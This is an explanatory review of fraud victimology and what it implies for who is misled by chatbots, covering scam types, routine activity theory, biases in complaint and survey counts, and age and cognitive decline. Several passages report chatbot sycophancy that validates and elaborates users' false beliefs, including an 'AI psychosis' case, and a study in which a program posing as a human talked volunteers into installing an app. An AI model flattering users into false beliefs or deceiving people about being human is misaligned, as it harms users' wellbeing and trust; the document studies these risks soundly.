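# What fraud victimology says about who is vulnerable to persuasive AI

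## Fraud victims, chatbot users and the outcomes being compared

Fraud victimology is the empirical study of whom fraudsters target, who complies, who loses money and why. It is part of victimology, the branch of criminology that studies crime victims, and it draws on surveys, complaint files, interviews and simulated scams. Most of this work predates chatbots, but it now interests people who study them because a chatbot user, like a fraud victim, can come to trust the other side of a conversation and act on something untrue.

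The evidence on chatbots is recent. For the most serious harms, it consists of media accounts, case reports, conceptual papers and some early clinical data, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026). Fraud research is much older, but whether its full list of risk factors applies to chatbot users depends on which outcome one is trying to predict.

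### Fraud and the main kinds of scam

Beals, DeLiema and Deevy (2015) wrote *Framework for a Taxonomy of Fraud* so that questions about fraud in a US national crime survey would be consistent. It defines fraud as knowing, intentional deception about promised goods, services or benefits, for monetary gain. The fraudster must persuade the victim to take part in a deal that no reasonable person would accept if they knew the truth. The fraud counts as completed only if the victim loses money.

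That leaves out identity theft, where a thief takes account details without persuading anybody, although *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a 2026 review, counts identity theft as fraud. It also leaves out the ordinary seller who exaggerates, because that seller intends to provide something of value, but Beals and colleagues concede that the distinction is often hard to make.

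They sort fraud against individuals into seven kinds, by what the victim expects to get:

- Investment fraud: the victim pays for shares, commodities or some other asset and expects returns that never come.
- Products and services fraud: the victim buys something worthless or nonexistent, such as phony insurance or a holiday rental that isn't there.
- Employment fraud: the victim pays for a job, a placement or a business opportunity that turns out to be fake.
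- Prize and grant fraud: the victim pays a fee to release a lottery win, an inheritance or a government grant.
- Phantom debt collection: the victim pays off a debt they never owed, often to someone posing as a court or the tax office.
- Charity fraud: the victim donates to a bogus cause.
- Relationship and trust fraud: the victim sends money to someone they take for a lover, a friend or a relative in trouble.

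Agencies use their own labels for fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the yearly tally from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists government impersonation separately from tech support fraud, in which the fraudster poses as customer support. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, uses the broader heading "imposter scams". People reported imposter scams more than any other fraud in 2025, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), but investment scams caused the largest losses, about half of the reported total.

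Romance-baiting is hard to place in any such list because the victim expects both a relationship and an investment return. The scammer builds affection over weeks by text, then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia and divides the scam into three stages. Workers send mass messages to find people who respond, then talk to them daily until they trust the persona. Senior staff take over for the last stage, on a trading platform that displays invented profits. Since the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, the same scam could be recorded as either romance or investment fraud. The gangs don't specialise much either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a single Cambodia-based group that used ChatGPT for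 investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes.

### Routine activity theory

Fraud victimology usually relies on routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979 to explain shifts in American crime patterns. They argued that a crime becomes likely when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is around to prevent it. For example, a burglary becomes likely when a thief finds a house with something worth taking while the neighbours are at work. The theory focuses more on what victims do each day than on what sort of people they are.

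DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) apply these terms to fraud in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*. A suitable target is someone a fraudster finds valuable, visible, accessible and vulnerable. Savings make a person a more valuable target. Answering calls from unknown numbers or entering prize draws makes them easier to find and reach, and loneliness or the lack of an emergency fund may make them more open to an offer. A guardian is a friend or relative who keeps an eye on the person's money or gives advice before a big decision. Cohen and Felson assumed that willing offenders are everywhere, as *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* explains, so researchers mostly study victims' routines rather than offenders.

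Offenders and targets no longer have to meet, because a scammer can reach anyone online at any hour. *Examining older adults' vulnerability to online health scams* therefore treats exposure to a scammer and victimisation as separate stages, which matters a great deal when researchers count victims.

The theory has had mixed success in explaining fraud. DeLiema and colleagues surveyed households, most of them elderly, that had responded to mail scams and whose addresses came from US postal inspectors. Risky routines, loneliness and money trouble were all associated with more frequent victimisation, which largely supports the "suitable target" part of the theory. But living with other people or seeing friends and family often made no difference, contrary to the "guardian" part. Reporting on this survey in *Do older adults' "routine activities" increase fraud risk?*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues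 (2025) call the results partial support and suggest that the quality of relationships may matter more than the amount of contact. Because every household had already responded to a scam, the survey compares more frequent victims with less frequent ones and can't show whether a watchful relative keeps people from falling for a scam in the first place.

### What a chatbot is

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational program built on a large language model. The model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes a reply by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of the conversation. Further training makes it follow instructions and keep a consistent manner. Whoever deploys the chatbot can also set its role, persona and rules through a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation and that users don't normally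 see.

Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements with no basis in fact. They are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the facts. Olisaeloka and colleagues trace sycophancy to the way developers tune their models for user satisfaction. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rated highly, which often means answers that agree with them. Together, these two tendencies can lead a chatbot to invent support for an idea the user brought to the conversation.

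### Money, opinions and beliefs

"Misled" can mean at least three things here, and a risk factor for one need not be a risk factor for the others.

Money lost is the outcome fraud victimology mostly cares about. It is an event, with a date and an amount.

A changed opinion is more ambiguous. Someone who changes their mind about a tax, for example, may end up with a better-founded view. Researchers can measure the change by asking people their opinion before and after, but a change isn't in itself a harm.

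It takes more to establish that someone holds a false belief against evidence, because the belief must be false and the person must have kept it after encountering good evidence against it. The extreme case is delusion, a fixed false belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. Only some of the false beliefs that develop or strengthen in conversation with a chatbot are delusions.

Fraud victims hold false beliefs too, while the scam is running. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. Yet many seem to have given up the belief once an agent explained. By the FBI's own estimate, its warnings saved these people about $226 million. In one case it lists as a success, agents stopped a man from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings. The estimate doesn't show how many victims kept paying after being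 warned. Still, the false belief in a typical fraud seems to depend on the victim hearing only the fraudster's side. A study of who loses money therefore doesn't necessarily show who would keep a false belief after hearing the other side.

### Three cases

Chatbots can be involved in misleading someone in three quite different ways.

| Case | Who wants something from the user | Where the claim comes from | Outcome most at stake |
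| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A criminal using a chatbot | The criminal | The criminal's script | Money lost |
| A chatbot instructed to persuade | Whoever wrote the instruction | The chatbot, following the instruction | An opinion changed |
| An ordinary chatbot that reinforces a belief | Nobody, so far as the belief is concerned | Often the user | A false belief held against evidence |

The last column gives only the usual pairing. A user can lose money because of a sales chatbot or a delusion.

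The analogy with fraud is close when a criminal is behind the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators combined ChatGPT prompts typed by hand with an automated chatbot. This meets Beals and colleagues' definition of fraud because the operators know the romance doesn't exist, want money, and have to persuade the target to pay. They use the chatbot as a tool, as earlier con artists used the telephone. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of their insiders about AI from late 2024 into 2025. All 34 reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a scam in which software ran the whole trust-building stage by itself.

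Findings from fraud research should apply to this case almost unchanged. The main reservation is that gangs may become less selective about their targets if automated conversation becomes cheap enough. They now drop people who look poor or doubtful because weeks of conversation are expensive.

A chatbot instructed to persuade resembles fraud less closely. Suppose a tenants' campaign sets up a housing-advice chatbot with a system prompt telling it to argue for rent caps whenever the subject allows. As in a con, somebody has a motive that the user may not know about. But the campaigners may sincerely believe the case for rent caps, the arguments may be sound, and they want agreement rather than anybody's savings. In Beals and colleagues' terms, this is closer to the exaggerating seller than to the fraudster, and calling the user a victim would prejudge the matter.

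Some fraud risk factors seem tied to what the fraudster offers. A person who can't cover an emergency bill has a reason to answer an offer of easy money, but it is hard to see why being short of money should make them quicker to accept an argument about rent. Other factors, like a general readiness to go along with requests, might well apply to both fraud and persuasion.

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment that falls between the dating agency and the rent campaign, because it involved deception and compliance but nobody lost money. Their program posed as a person, texted volunteers for a week using methods from scammers' playbooks, and then asked them to install a harmless app. The program got 46% to install it, compared with 18% for human partners given the same task. With 22 participants, recruited around one university, the experiment is too small to show much about which people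 comply.

The analogy is weakest for an ordinary chatbot with no aim of its own. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man in Ontario who used ChatGPT to help with his son's assignment and, over three weeks, became convinced he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. The man, who had no previous psychiatric diagnosis, grew anxious and paranoid and lost sleep and appetite. The account rests on Canadian news coverage of his allegations against OpenAI, so it is largely his side of the story. Press and clinicians have started to call such episodes "AI psychosis", a provisional label rather than an established diagnosis.

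Very little of the definition of fraud fits his case. Nobody knew that the formula was worthless and told him otherwise for gain. Developers do have a commercial motive to satisfy users, and they tune their models accordingly, but OpenAI had no stake in whether he believed in this formula or any other. A con artist also has to persuade the victim to believe a story, whereas in cases like this one the user often supplies the story and the chatbot agrees and elaborates. If so, wariness of strangers may protect people less than a habit of doubting their own ideas.

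Routine activity theory also fits less well when there is no offender. "Suitable target" loses much of its meaning, because value, visibility and accessibility describe what draws a fraudster to someone. A chatbot with no fraudster behind it doesn't select people for their savings, and the user starts the conversation. The idea of vulnerability still applies. The idea of a guardian may apply too, since Olisaeloka and colleagues contrast the chatbot's steady affirmation with the family, friends and clinicians who might push back.

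The fraud evidence needs to show whether the same people are misled in all three cases, and for the same reasons. The same people could be misled for different reasons. Lonely people, for example, might lose money to romance scams more often because scammers target them, and be misled by chatbots more often because they spend longer talking to them. Loneliness would then predict both outcomes, but advice to distrust strangers would help only against the scammers.

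## How fraud victims are counted and what the counts miss

A count of fraud victims can't show whether lonely people lose more money because scammers reach them more often or because they go along with more of the scams that reach them. It also leaves out people who kept quiet about a loss or never noticed it, who may differ from the victims who come forward. These problems affect most of the risk factors in the fraud literature, so it's worth knowing where a figure came from before applying it to chatbot users.

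### From contact to loss

To lose money, a person has to come into contact with a scam, engage with it (by replying, say, or staying on the line) and then pay. The share of a group that becomes victims is therefore:

P(victim) = P(exposed) × P(engages if exposed) × P(loses money if engaged)

This is the ordinary rule for chaining conditional probabilities, so it holds for any group and any scam. The hard part is measuring the terms. Here is an invented example:

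| | Exposed | Engages if exposed | Loses money if engaged | Victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.8% |
| Group B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.8% |

A researcher who asked only about losses would correctly find no difference in losses between the groups, and one who sent everyone the same fake scam would correctly find that group B was twice as likely to respond. Susceptibility, the chance that a person complies once exposed, is the product of the last two terms, which is 8% in group A and 12% in group B.

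The groups also need different help. If call blocking cut group A's exposure to group B's level, A's victim rate would fall to 3.2%. Group B is already less exposed, but teaching its members to engage as rarely as group A does would lower their rate to 2.4%.

Real data on these steps are scarce. The best known come from *Exposed to Scams*, a 2019 survey by the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust and the Stanford Center on Longevity. It covered 1,408 people in the US and Canada who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of nonprofits that handles consumer complaints. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money. So 53% engaged, and about 43% of them lost money.

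How the scam reached people made a large difference. Among those who encountered it on social media, 91% engaged and 53% lost money, so about 58% of those who engaged lost money. This group differed from the whole sample more in how often people engaged than in how often those who engaged lost money.

Some of that gap could come from who bothers to report. People report threatening phone calls that they hung up on, but probably few report a fake shop whose advert they scrolled past. The survey also provides no information about the exposure step, because everyone in it had encountered a scam. Its 23% is the share of *reporters* who lost money, so it shouldn't be read as the success rate of scams in general.

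Fraud researchers mostly rely on four sources of data, and each covers a different part of the chain:

| Source | Who is in it | What it can measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints to authorities | People who noticed a scam and reported it | Reported cases and losses |
| Population surveys | Members of the public who agree to answer | P(victim), and sometimes the separate steps |
| Samples of known victims | People who responded to a scam or lost money | Differences among victims |
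| Susceptibility tests | Volunteers, students or employees | Something close to P(engages if exposed) |

### Complaints to authorities

The FTC and its partners received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with reported losses of $15.9 billion. The FBI counted 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for the same year.

Adding the FBI and FTC totals together would count some losses twice, because the FBI passes some of its complaints to the FTC's database. AARP, the US organisation for people over 50, also notes that the FBI collects reports of internet-based crime, while the FTC deals with consumer scams more broadly. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that fraud accounts for only about 453,000 of the FBI's complaints but $17.7 billion of the losses.

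In *Consumer Protection*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress that the government has no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of the number of scams. The FBI's complaint form has no field for marking a complaint as a scam, and the FBI had to compile a total specially when the GAO asked for one.

Most fraud victims don't report it. In FTC surveys of mass-market fraud, 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Bagdoyan cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. The figures differ partly because they cover different frauds and places to complain.

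The FTC's yearly report on older consumers (2025) describes a more direct check. A researcher used customer records from nine of the agency's own cases to see whether each affected customer had complained. In cases with an average loss under $1,000, 2.0% of affected customers had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases with higher average losses. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, although losses that large make up 93% of the money in the FTC's database.

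The gap matters a great deal for estimates of the total cost. For 2024, the FTC divided reported losses by these reporting rates:

- $154 million in losses under $1,000, divided by 0.02, gives about $7.7 billion.
- $12.6 billion in larger losses, divided by 0.067, gives about $188 billion.

That makes roughly $196 billion in all. When the FTC instead assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it, the total fell to $31.3 billion, so one assumption about one group of victims changes the estimate sixfold. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the FBI's 2025 total by 7.1 and gets $148.2 billion. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) reports that the FTC's 2025 range for Americans over 60 alone is about $13 billion to $119.5 billion. Any single figure for the true cost of fraud depends on assumptions like these.

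For working out who is at risk, knowing which victims are missing from the counts matters more than knowing how many. If people report large losses more readily than small ones, complaint files will overrepresent people with a lot to lose. Suppose groups A and B above have 100,000 members each, and therefore 4,800 victims each, but group A's victims lose small sums and group B's lose large ones. At the FTC's reporting rates, group A would file 96 complaints and group B about 322. Group B would appear more than three times as vulnerable, even though both groups have the same victim rate.

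Dollar totals exaggerate this further. Among older people who reported a loss in 2025, the 6% who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). A chart of losses by group therefore mostly shows which groups had the very large losses.

Complaints don't always mean that anyone lost money, either. About 74% of the 2024 fraud reports from people over 60 mentioned no loss, so a high number of complaints from a group may partly reflect how alert its members are. Age patterns in complaint files also call for caution because a change as small as a website redesign can alter who complains. After the FTC made its reporting website easier to use, reports rose substantially, and two economists found that they rose most among older adults.

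Complaint files are even less help with psychological risk factors. Only 45% of the 2024 fraud reports included so much as the person's age.

### Shame and victims who don't know

Some victims don't report fraud because they are ashamed. *The Psychology of Internet Fraud Victimisation* (Norris, Brookes and Dowell, 2019), a review of 34 studies, cites a British report which found that scam victims who blamed themselves were less likely to report the crime. Victims with active social networks were more likely to report it. If that holds generally, complaint files under-represent lonely victims and make loneliness look like a weaker risk factor than it is.

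Relatives fill some of this gap by reporting fraud on a victim's behalf. The FTC finds that the median loss in these reports is higher than in reports victims file themselves, in every age group. Perhaps relatives report mainly when a loss is too big to hide. If so, victims with small losses or no close relatives are more likely to go unrecorded.

Other victims don't report fraud because they don't know they have been defrauded. Most of the cryptocurrency investors the FBI warned in 2025 didn't know they were being scammed. Someone who gives to a bogus charity may never find out.

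Surveys, like complaint records, miss victims who don't know they were defrauded, because those victims will tell an interviewer that nothing happened. Suppose 10% of very trusting people lose money to fraud, against 5% of everyone else. If half of the trusting victims never find out, a survey would record about 5% in both groups, and trust would appear to make no difference. The same problem could arise with any trait that makes people both easier to fool and slower to notice.

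### Population surveys

In a population survey, researchers ask a broad sample of the public about fraud, so the sample includes victims who never complained, as well as non-victims to compare with victims. These surveys are also the best way to get a base rate, which is how common victimisation is in the whole group before considering any risk factor.

The drawback of such surveys is that most of the victims they count lost very little. In the FTC's 2017 survey, the median loss was $100, and three quarters of victims who gave an amount lost $250 or less. By contrast, 13% of people who reported a loss to the FTC in 2024 had lost $10,000 or more.

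Ruinous losses are rare, so even a big survey catches few of them. *Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AARP survey that reached 4,596 American adults by phone and online in January 2020. If one adult in 500 lost a five-figure sum in a given year (a made-up rate), a sample that size would include about nine such people, too few to say much about risk factors. A population survey's profile of "fraud victims" therefore mostly describes people who lost small sums, often in ordinary purchases, and it may be a poor guide to who falls for romance-baiting.

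Surveys also miss people who are too ill to take part or who won't talk to interviewers. People who hang up on strangers presumably hang up on survey companies too. If so, surveys leave out some of the most cautious people, and caution will look less protective than it is.

Readers need to keep the formula in mind even when a survey is accurate. Mitra and colleagues cite Dutch survey research that found a higher risk of victimisation among frequent internet users. Frequent users may be easier to fool, but they also see more scams. Unless the researchers asked about contact and engagement as well as losses, we can't tell which explains the higher risk. The same problem arises when studying heavy chatbot users.

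### Samples of known victims

Population surveys include few severe cases, so researchers studying serious losses often start from a list of victims. The list might come from a court case or, as in DeLiema and colleagues' survey of mail-scam respondents, from postal inspectors.

But, like that survey, such a list leaves out everyone who threw the letter away. If 40% of the victims on a list live alone, we can't tell whether living alone is linked to being defrauded until we know what share of non-victims live alone. The comparison group also needs to have had similar exposure to scams. Otherwise, the study could be comparing people on scammers' mailing lists with people who aren't on them, and the traits it finds may only be those that get people onto the lists.

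The direction of the bias depends on who compiled the list. Court records over-represent schemes big enough to prosecute. Mitra and colleagues also use 450 accounts that people posted to a Reddit forum about scams, which leaves out victims who didn't realise what had happened to them, don't use Reddit or didn't want to tell strangers about it. Self-selected accounts of harm from chatbots have a similar weakness.

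Researchers also usually measure victims' traits after the fraud, which may already have changed them. This problem affects population surveys too. A person who has just lost $20,000, for example, is less able to meet an unexpected bill, so victims would look financially fragile in a survey even if they had all been comfortable beforehand. Fraud could also cause depression and isolation, through shame or family quarrels over the money.

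Reverse causation can also hide a real risk factor. Someone who lost their savings because they trusted people too readily may trust hardly anyone a year later. A survey taken then could show that victims are less trusting than average. Victims also learn about scams from being defrauded, so the survey could miss how little they knew beforehand.

Mitra and colleagues combine seven factors into an index of vulnerability to online scams and report that it separates victims from non-victims much better than two existing indices. But their factors include a person's past experience with scams and the harm scams have done, so the index partly separates people by whether they have already been scammed. The two existing indices were also easy to outperform, because one rates software flaws and the other rates the social disadvantages of whole communities.

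The remedy is to measure people first and then wait to see who loses money. This is slow and expensive because most participants will never become victims. *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults* (Beach, Czaja and colleagues, 2020) reports only the first round of one such study, which follows 720 Americans aged 60 and over, so it can't show who later loses money.

### Susceptibility tests

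Researchers can test people with a fake scam instead of waiting for a real one. Everyone in the test is exposed to the same scam, so any difference between people must arise after exposure. Researchers also observe the responses directly, so shame and forgetting distort the results less.

Beach and colleagues ask participants to read six scam pitches, including a sweepstakes and a Medicare phishing message, and rate how credible each one is from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 scores no points, 2 to 4 scores one point, and 5 or more scores two points, so totals run from 0 to 12.

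This test is quick and harmless, but its scores can mislead. Someone who rates all six pitches at 2, which is close to disbelief, scores 6, while someone who finds two completely convincing and dismisses the other four scores 4. The second person seems to be in more danger, because one convincing scam is enough to lose a lot of money. The test may therefore measure a general reluctance to rule things out as much as a readiness to pay.

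Simulated phishing comes closer to real behaviour. Phishing is the use of fake messages to get people to hand over passwords or other details. In one experiment that Norris and colleagues review, researchers posing as the Information Services department emailed university staff and asked them to verify their accounts. The staff didn't know it was a test. This matters because people who know a study is about phishing get better at spotting it, and in role-play versions, where participants sort through a fictional person's inbox, some will guess what is being studied.

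Phishing tests measure a decision that takes a few seconds, so they are likely to pick out people who are hurried, distracted or in the habit of answering every email. They don't measure whether someone would keep talking to a stranger for six weeks, or needs money badly enough to try a dubious investment. They therefore probably overstate how much attention and computer habits matter, and understate how much loneliness and financial need do. This is a serious limitation when applying the results to chatbots, because the worrying cases usually involve long conversations.

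Much of the psychological literature has this bias. Norris and colleagues found that most of the studies in their review were about phishing. Of the six that dealt mainly with how scam messages work, three tested students and one tested university staff. Students are mostly young, educated and used to computers, so testing them reveals little about the effects of age or education. A factor that makes no difference among students might matter a lot in the wider population. The studies in the review also measured such different outcomes that Norris and colleagues decided against pooling the results statistically.

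It isn't clear that the research has improved much since Norris and colleagues' review. Mitra and colleagues criticize earlier studies of who falls for scams because they often measured people after the incident, relied on people's own accounts of what happened, or used narrow samples. But they discuss only a handful of studies, some of which predate the review.

### Checking a claimed risk factor

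Before relying on a claim that some trait makes people vulnerable, it is worth asking:

1. **Which step does it affect?** If the researchers counted only losses, the trait may just mean that a person meets more scams.
2. **When did they measure it?** A trait measured after the loss could be a result of the fraud.
3. **Who did they compare the victims with?** The best comparison is with people who met the same scam and didn't pay.
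4. **Could the trait affect who notices or reports?** Shame, isolation and poor memory all could.
5. **What sort of scam was it, and how much did people lose?** Findings about $100 purchases may not carry over to lost life savings.
6. **Did anyone lose anything?** Rating a story as credible or clicking a link is some way short of handing over money.
7. **What is the base rate?** If 5% of people become victims, a trait that doubles the risk still leaves 90% of those who have it unharmed.

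## Weighing age and cognitive decline

Most people would probably name old age first as a risk factor, and American law already treats it as one. In *The Age of Fraud*, Toomey (2023) describes how the states and the federal government now punish scams against seniors more harshly and let financial institutions monitor older clients' accounts and freeze them quickly. Toomey notes that legislators did this without thoroughly understanding whether seniors fall victim more often than other people.

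Many surveys suggest that older people are not defrauded more often than younger people. But older victims lose larger sums, and most victims of some scams are old. Cognitive decline is a separate, more plausible risk factor, although the findings on it are less consistent than the studies' titles suggest.

### Surveys of fraud by age

Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014), in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence*, reviewed research on how common consumer fraud is at different ages. They found no clear sign that older people are defrauded more often, and some evidence that they are defrauded less often when all kinds of fraud are taken together. But they thought the surveys were too flawed to settle the question.

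Their main complaint was that psychologists see memory and reasoning decline with age in laboratory tests and infer that older people are easier to defraud, and so lose money to fraud more often. Ross told Infotel (2014) that researchers who argue this way "never actually assess consumer fraud". Laboratory results can even be the opposite of what happens in everyday life. Setting out Ross's case in *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that younger people do better on laboratory tests of prospective memory (remembering to do something you meant to do), but older people do better at it in everyday life.

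Shang and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence that older adults are over-represented among victims of online fraud. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also report that none of the studies measured how common online fraud is among older people.

A large European survey is more useful. Kemp and Erades Pérez (2023), in *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society*, analysed answers from about 26,700 people:

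| Age | Reported any fraud | Reported online fraud | Lost no money, among those reporting any fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–34 | 57.2% | 38.5% | 71.8% |
| 35–49 | 61.8% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
| 50–64 | 55.7% | 30.5% | 76.5% |
| 65 and over | 46.7% | 17.7% | 80.0% |

"Fraud" is defined broadly here. It includes a call from a fake bank asking for personal details, whether or not the person gave any, so the first two columns mostly measure exposure. Combining the first and last columns gives a rough figure for people who lost money: about 16% of the youngest group and 9% of the oldest. Older people may be more likely to miss or hide a loss, but this would explain the whole gap only if the survey missed more than two fifths of the older people who lost money and none of the younger ones.

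Much of the difference seems to come from people's daily habits. People who never shopped online had about one-third the odds of reporting online fraud compared with monthly shoppers. When Kemp and Erades Pérez held internet use, shopping and other habits constant, the over-65s had higher odds of reporting any kind of fraud than any younger group, though still lower odds of online fraud. Since the survey counts attempts, the higher odds could just mean that scammers phone older people more.

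American evidence comes mostly from the Health and Retirement Study, which has re-interviewed a large sample of older Americans every two years since 1992. In the 2008 to 2012 rounds, according to *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization*, people reported less fraud the older they were. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, took 304 people interviewed in 2018 and checked who reported a later fraud in 2022. Age made no detectable difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01 per year and a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.07. Between people twenty years apart in age, that interval compounds to anything from less than half the odds to nearly four times as high. Only 19 of the 304 reported a fraud, so the study can't rule out a large effect of age in either direction.

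Experiments that show everybody the same scam remove differences in exposure. Nolte and colleagues (2021), in *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams*, asked younger, middle-aged and older adults how likely they were to respond to five solicitations based on real pandemic products and scams. According to Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, willingness to respond did not differ by age, and the older adults saw the offers as riskier and less beneficial. Nolte and colleagues had expected older adults to see more benefit and less risk, and so be more willing to respond. Stated intentions are weak evidence of what people would do with their money, but the comparison between ages is fair.

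### How many older people are defrauded

The usual estimate is that fraud affects about 1 in 18 older Americans a year. It comes from a 2017 meta-analysis by Burnes and colleagues, which pooled 12 studies with 41,711 participants and estimated the share of victims at 5.4% for a single year and 5.6% for periods of up to five years. These figures are oddly close, since far more people should experience fraud over five years than over one. People may forget older incidents, or the studies with longer periods may have asked about fewer kinds of fraud.

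The way interviewers ask about fraud affects the measured rate more than the period their questions cover. Studies that asked about a list of specific scams found a rate of 7.1%, compared with 3.6% for studies that asked one general question. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* that all 12 studies relied on interviews and carried a moderate to high risk of bias.

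The figure is probably out of date as well. Leguizamon and colleagues found that the share of Health and Retirement Study participants reporting fraud in the previous five years rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. The study used a single general question, which tends to undercount fraud, though some participants may have counted scams that failed.

None of this shows whether age is a risk factor, because that would require a comparable estimate for younger people. The 1 in 18 figure also covers only cognitively intact people, so it excludes those with cognitive impairment, who are arguably the most vulnerable.

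### Larger losses and particular scams

The best evidence for the popular view is the size of older victims' losses. Americans aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI in 2025 and reported losing $7.7 billion, according to PureSource News. They filed about 20% of that year's complaints but accounted for 37% of the losses. Their average loss was nearly $38,500, almost double the average for younger victims.

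Median losses, which a few enormous cases would barely affect, also rise with age. People in their twenties reported a median loss of $305 in 2025, according to *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025* (2026). The FTC put the 2023 median at $804 for people in their seventies and $1,450 for those 80 and over, and its 2024 median for the older group was above $1,600.

Older victims may lose more money because they have more savings, so a larger loss doesn't necessarily mean they were easier to fool. DeLiema and Witt (2022), in *Risk Factors and Impact of Financial Fraud on Older Adults*, analysed FTC complaints and found that older adults were less likely than people aged 30 and under to report having lost money, but lost hundreds of dollars more when they did. According to The Active Age's *Scams against older adults have quadrupled since 2020*, the FTC suggests that the rate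 may be lower because older adults are better at avoiding a loss or because they are more willing to report a scam that failed. The complaint data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some evidence points the other way. DeLiema et al. (2018) cite a 2013 FINRA Investor Education Foundation survey in which older Americans were more likely to be targets of fraud and more likely to lose money once targeted. If that's right, their extra risk doesn't come only from being targeted more often.

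The pattern also depends on the type of scam. In 2024, reports of money lost to tech support scams were five times as common among Americans aged 60 and over as among younger adults, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. Older people also disproportionately report lottery, romance and government impersonation scams, according to the FTC.

*Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021) uses customer databases that investigators seized from four mail fraud organisations, covering more than 2 million American victims. The databases are an unusually good source because they include victims whether or not they noticed or admitted a loss. In psychic scams, repeat victimisation rose with age. The 10,000 people who responded most often, between 82 and 562 times each, were about 78 years old. They make up only roughly half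 a percent of the victims, so this is strong evidence that a small group of older people is in serious trouble, but much weaker evidence about older people in general.

Japanese police recorded 16,851 scam cases in 2019, with losses of about ¥31.6 billion, and in 83.7% of them the victim was an older adult. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* (Ueno, Daiku et al., 2021) cites this figure and concludes that consumer fraud against older people is more common in Japan than in the United States.

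The figure seems to cover only what Japanese police call "special fraud", in which a caller pretends to be a relative, an official or someone else the victim would trust, so it would leave out most of the small online purchases that go wrong for younger people. Ueno and colleagues also suggest that older Japanese women are more often at home during the day to answer the phone or the door. Women made up 65.3% of the victims over 65, yet men scored as more susceptible on their questionnaire. Men may admit more on questionnaires, but the mismatch is what we would expect if being at home matters more than being gullible.

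The surveys and the police figures don't really conflict. Surveys capture a lot of online fraud with small losses, which younger people encounter more often, while police files and seized databases capture phone and postal fraud with large losses, where the victims are much older.

### Cognitive decline

Most people over 65 don't have dementia, so a comparison of age groups can miss even a strong effect of cognitive decline. Mild cognitive impairment is a decline in memory or reasoning that is greater than age alone would explain but not severe enough to count as dementia.

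Much of the research comes from Rush University in Chicago, whose Memory and Aging Project clinically examines older volunteers every year. James, Boyle and Bennett (2014) gave a short questionnaire to 639 older people without dementia. Shang and colleagues report that participants in that study scored as more susceptible to scams if they were older, had poorer cognition or wellbeing, or knew less about money and health. They also cite another paper by Boyle's group, which found a correlation of −0.30 between overall cognition and susceptibility. Squaring that gives 0.09, so differences in cognition go with about 9% of the variation in susceptibility scores, which makes cognition a poor basis for picking out susceptible individuals.

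In 2019 Boyle and colleagues reported that low scam awareness can come years before dementia (Rush University, *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia*). They asked 935 people without dementia five questions, such as how willing they were to listen to sales pitches, and then followed them for six years on average. About 150 developed Alzheimer's dementia and 255 developed mild cognitive impairment. Among the 264 who died during the study, those with low awareness had more of the brain changes typical of Alzheimer's disease.

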